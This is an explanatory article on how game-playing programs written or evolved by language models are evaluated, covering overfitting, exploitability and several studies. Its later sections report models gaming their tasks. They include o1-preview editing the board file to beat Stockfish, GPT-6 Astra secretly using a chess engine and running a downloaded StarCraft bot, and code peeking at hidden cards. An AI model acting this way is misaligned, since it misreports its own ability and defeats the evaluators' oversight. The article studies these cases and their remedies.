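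Part of that drop, which appears in all six rows, may have occurred because the new opponents were stronger. With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve's win rate fell by 44 percentage points and FAMOU's by only 13, which suggests that the fixed pool led to overfitting. With Gemini, however, FAMOU's fell by 25 points and ShinkaEvolve's by 19. FAMOU's advantage is more consistent in its win rate against the new opponents, which was higher with both language models. But each row is based on only three runs, and FAMOU's results with Gemini varied a lot between runs.

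The language models also added tactics that the starting programs lacked. Before each move, one program simulates the next second and a half for each of 23 headings, a method adapted from robotics. A program that FAMOU produced came first in the contest's round-robin on real hardware and third in simulation, so it could beat more than its training opponents.

### Which change helped?

All three systems ran for 400 iterations, but FAMOU used more computation because its retests and growing pool required extra games. Some of its lead may come from the extra computation.

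Li, Ge and colleagues tried to separate the effects by switching off one feature at a time in tests with Gemini. Their score weighted win rate at 70% and winning margin at 30%.

| Version of FAMOU | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.521 |
| Without adding champions to the pool | 0.450 |
| Without extra weight for difficult opponents | 0.424 |
| Without 20-game retests | 0.385 |
| Without all three | 0.432 |

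Oddly, removing only the retests lowered the score more than removing all three features. Each of these experiments ran once, and the complete system's score had a standard deviation of 0.108 over its three Gemini runs, so a single unlucky run could produce most of these gaps. The evidence that adding champions helps is weak (p = 0.084). The score also combines results against all ten opponents, so it can't show which feature helped against the new ones.

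Another reason to retest programs is that, in preliminary tests, scores from three games per opponent had almost no correlation (0.11) with scores from 20 to 40 games. A program that wins half its games against an opponent will win three in a row one time in eight. A search that tries hundreds of programs and keeps those with the best three-game scores will therefore keep many that were lucky, even if the pool of opponents is well chosen.

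### Measuring exploitability instead

New opponents are only a sample of the possible ones, so a program may still have a weakness that none of them exploits. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) warn that testing against fixed baselines can reward brittle agents that exploit flaws specific to one opponent. They therefore calculated exploitability exactly for three small games.

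The system uses a language model to write code for general rules for searching through possible moves, which have to work in every game, and code for specific knowledge about each of 50 training games. Programs play against a frozen opponent until they beat it nearly all the time or stop improving. A champion that passes a fresh set of games then becomes the next frozen opponent.

The researchers also recorded results against a player that moves at random, but did not count them when scoring the search rules. A program can beat such a player just by capturing whatever it can on the next move. In his rock-paper-scissors round-robin, by contrast, Billings counted wins over weak players in full.

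The scores that guided this search did not include exploitability. The table gives exploitability in each game's payoff units, averaged over independent runs. The search programs examined 1,000 simulated continuations per decision.

| Strategy | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| Standard search | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| Model-written search rules | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
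| The same, with model-written move preferences and evaluations | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| The same, with model-written guesses about hidden information | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| Equilibrium solver, 100 iterations | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

The new search rules cut exploitability by more than a third in Leduc poker and by about a quarter in Kuhn poker, but made almost no difference in Liar's dice. They also ranked above the standard search in 62% of 19 games held out of training and 70% of 360 newly generated ones. This is good evidence of general strength, even though the programs remained far from equilibrium. In Leduc poker, the best of them was more than nine times as exploitable as the equilibrium solver's strategy, although the solver has an easier task because it works out each small game in advance.

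The code that guesses an opponent's hidden cards or dice seems to have made play more exploitable in Leduc poker and Liar's dice. Li, Schultz and colleagues suggest that it infers too much from the opponent's actions, so a worst-case opponent can mislead it. Professional poker players take the same risk when they act on a guess about an opponent's hand. The harm is probably smaller than the table suggests, since the guesses raised exploitability by an average of only 0.06 in Leduc poker and 0.02 in Liar's dice across all settings.

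A program can also win at cards by reading the opponent's hand from the simulator's memory. Li, Schultz and colleagues consider this a main way model-written code goes wrong, so they reject programs whose guesses contradict what the player has seen. As they describe it, that check would still pass a program that copied the opponent's real cards, since those are always consistent with what the player has seen. They also inspect the code that computes move preferences and evaluations to make sure it uses only permitted information.

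### Beating Stockfish by changing the game

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities of AI systems, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human. The models played Black and entered their moves through a command line, which also let them run other commands on the computer.

Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 readily interfered with the game, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers prompted them to. Some models used Stockfish to choose their moves, and others overwrote the game's files. Klein writes in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that some models could not work out how to cheat.

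A press report quoted in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) says the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model in January and February 2025. According to the report, o1-preview tried to cheat 37% of the time and R1 11% of the time. When it was losing one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the file that recorded where the pieces stood, giving itself a dominant position, and its opponent resigned.

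Critics objected that nothing in the instruction ruled out editing the file. They argued that a programmer might edit the same file to see how Stockfish behaves in lost positions, and nobody would call that cheating. The models also had not bypassed any security or gained an unfair advantage over anyone in a tournament, they said. One critic added that an experiment has to rule out such innocent interpretations before it counts as evidence that models are inclined to cheat.

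One researcher on the team accepted that the set-up was somewhat ambiguous but still thought the behaviour was closer to cheating. Nearly all chess games follow well-known rules, and the models know them.

The critics have a good point that what counts as "cheating" depends on what the players have agreed to. But "win against this engine" is still a poor objective, because if it did allow a model to edit the board, winning required much less than the ability to play chess.

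Other researchers have worded such instructions more carefully. In their chess tests, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tell models to "play your strongest move", because a model might otherwise reasonably think the game was friendly. They also ask for a move, whereas Palisade asked for a result.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues argue that if at least one model rarely exploits a task, the task probably gives a usable signal even if it is ambiguous. Some models in the chess study did not interfere with the game, but this does not settle the dispute. A model may have understood the intention or been unable to find a way to interfere.

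### How much the wording matters

In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) tested the effect of wording with a game of noughts and crosses that existed only as text. Malmqvist gave three reasoning models a description of a nearly finished game against a perfect opponent and asked what they would do next. The description listed editing files among the available actions. The table shows how often the models chose to edit a file, averaged over all three.

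| Additional instruction | Chose to edit a file |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Aim to win | 2% |
| Do anything to succeed | 42.0% |
| Play as an "evil" agent | 44.7% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 77.3% |
| Never consider a losing move | 1% |

These figures are hard to interpret because the model can't win from this position by legal moves, even if its opponent blunders. Three squares are empty, the model can take at most two of them, and no two would complete a line. Telling the model to find a creative way to win, however hopeless the position looks, is therefore close to asking it to do something other than play. Under the last instruction in the table, the models left the game in 57% of trials, which follows the instruction literally because leaving avoids making a losing move.

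The experiment shows that models can respond strongly to a few words of encouragement. It is weaker evidence of what they would do in a real game, because they only stated an intention and nothing happened afterwards.

Explicitly forbidding the relevant exploit also helps. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this in each of their eight settings, every model but one exploited the task less often, and the exception had rarely done so anyway. The rate dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but fell less in the coding tasks. The researchers point out that in practice nobody could list every possible exploit in advance.

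They also compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being the same model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. This training raised the rate of exploiting by 32% to 170%. That fits the chess study, in which the two models that interfered readily were both reasoning models.

### Newer models

Newer models still do this. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* describes a September 2026 test by Goodhart Labs in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played White against Stockfish. The instructions told Astra that the test measured its own chess ability and that only a win would score. They did not forbid using a chess engine, and one was available on the computer. Astra used it in 18 of 20 games.

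The objection to Palisade's instruction is weaker here because the task stated its purpose. Astra's moves were also legal, but they weren't evidence of its own ability, which the test was meant to measure.

echohive's author repeated the test with different software and found that Astra used the engine in three of ten games. In one of them, it openly announced that it would use the engine, then ran 63 searches and won. In ten more games, the author began with a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that did not mention engines. Astra never used the engine and lost all ten. This is an encouraging result from a very small sample. If the agreement had made no difference and exactly three of the 20 runs were going to use the engine, all three would have fallen in the first group about 11% of the time. The drop from 18 in 20 to three in ten, before anyone added the agreement, also suggests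 that the surrounding software or settings matter a great deal.

A model's behaviour in one game poorly predicts its behaviour elsewhere. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports results from CheatBench, a test in which the Center for AI Safety planted shortcuts in ten kinds of task without expressly forbidding them. Astra attempted to cheat least often overall, at 48.2%, despite its record in the chess test, and xAI's Grok 4.6 did so most often, at 81.5%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in only 5% of certain game tasks but in every knowledge-work task, such as writing reports.

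### Why new opponents don't expose tampering

ShinkaEvolve's capture-the-flag programs followed the rules, and testing them against five new opponents showed how narrow their strategies were. The same test would not have exposed o1-preview's method, because a model that can rewrite the position can beat any engine on that computer. The method would fail if the researchers kept the record of the game on a machine that the model could not alter.

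The two problems also need different remedies. Adding opponents to the pool can improve an overfitted program, but a model that wins by tampering can still do so. Securing the files stops the tampering but doesn't help a program that beats only its training opponents. Billings likewise needed a separate rule against tampering in his rock-paper-scissors contests.

Models can also borrow a strong player, and neither remedy prevents this. Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft* describes StarSkirmish, a project in which language models write programs to play StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of the game AlphaStar played. In the project's longer version, the models improve their programs while climbing through five levels of opponents. The top level contains the best programs written by people, including Stardust.

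On 2 October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was struggling at StarCraft against two programs, one written by Claude and the other by a human. It downloaded another program, Stardust, and ran that instead of its own. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reports a debate over whether this was rule-breaking or resourcefulness.

Stardust plays by the rules of StarCraft and is strong against a wide range of opponents, so testing it against new ones would not have revealed a problem. Someone who only needed a good StarCraft program might have been happy with the downloaded one. But Kai McPheeters, who runs StarSkirmish, wanted to know how well the models could write one, so he restored Astra's earlier code. Astra later made progress against strong opponents with its own program.
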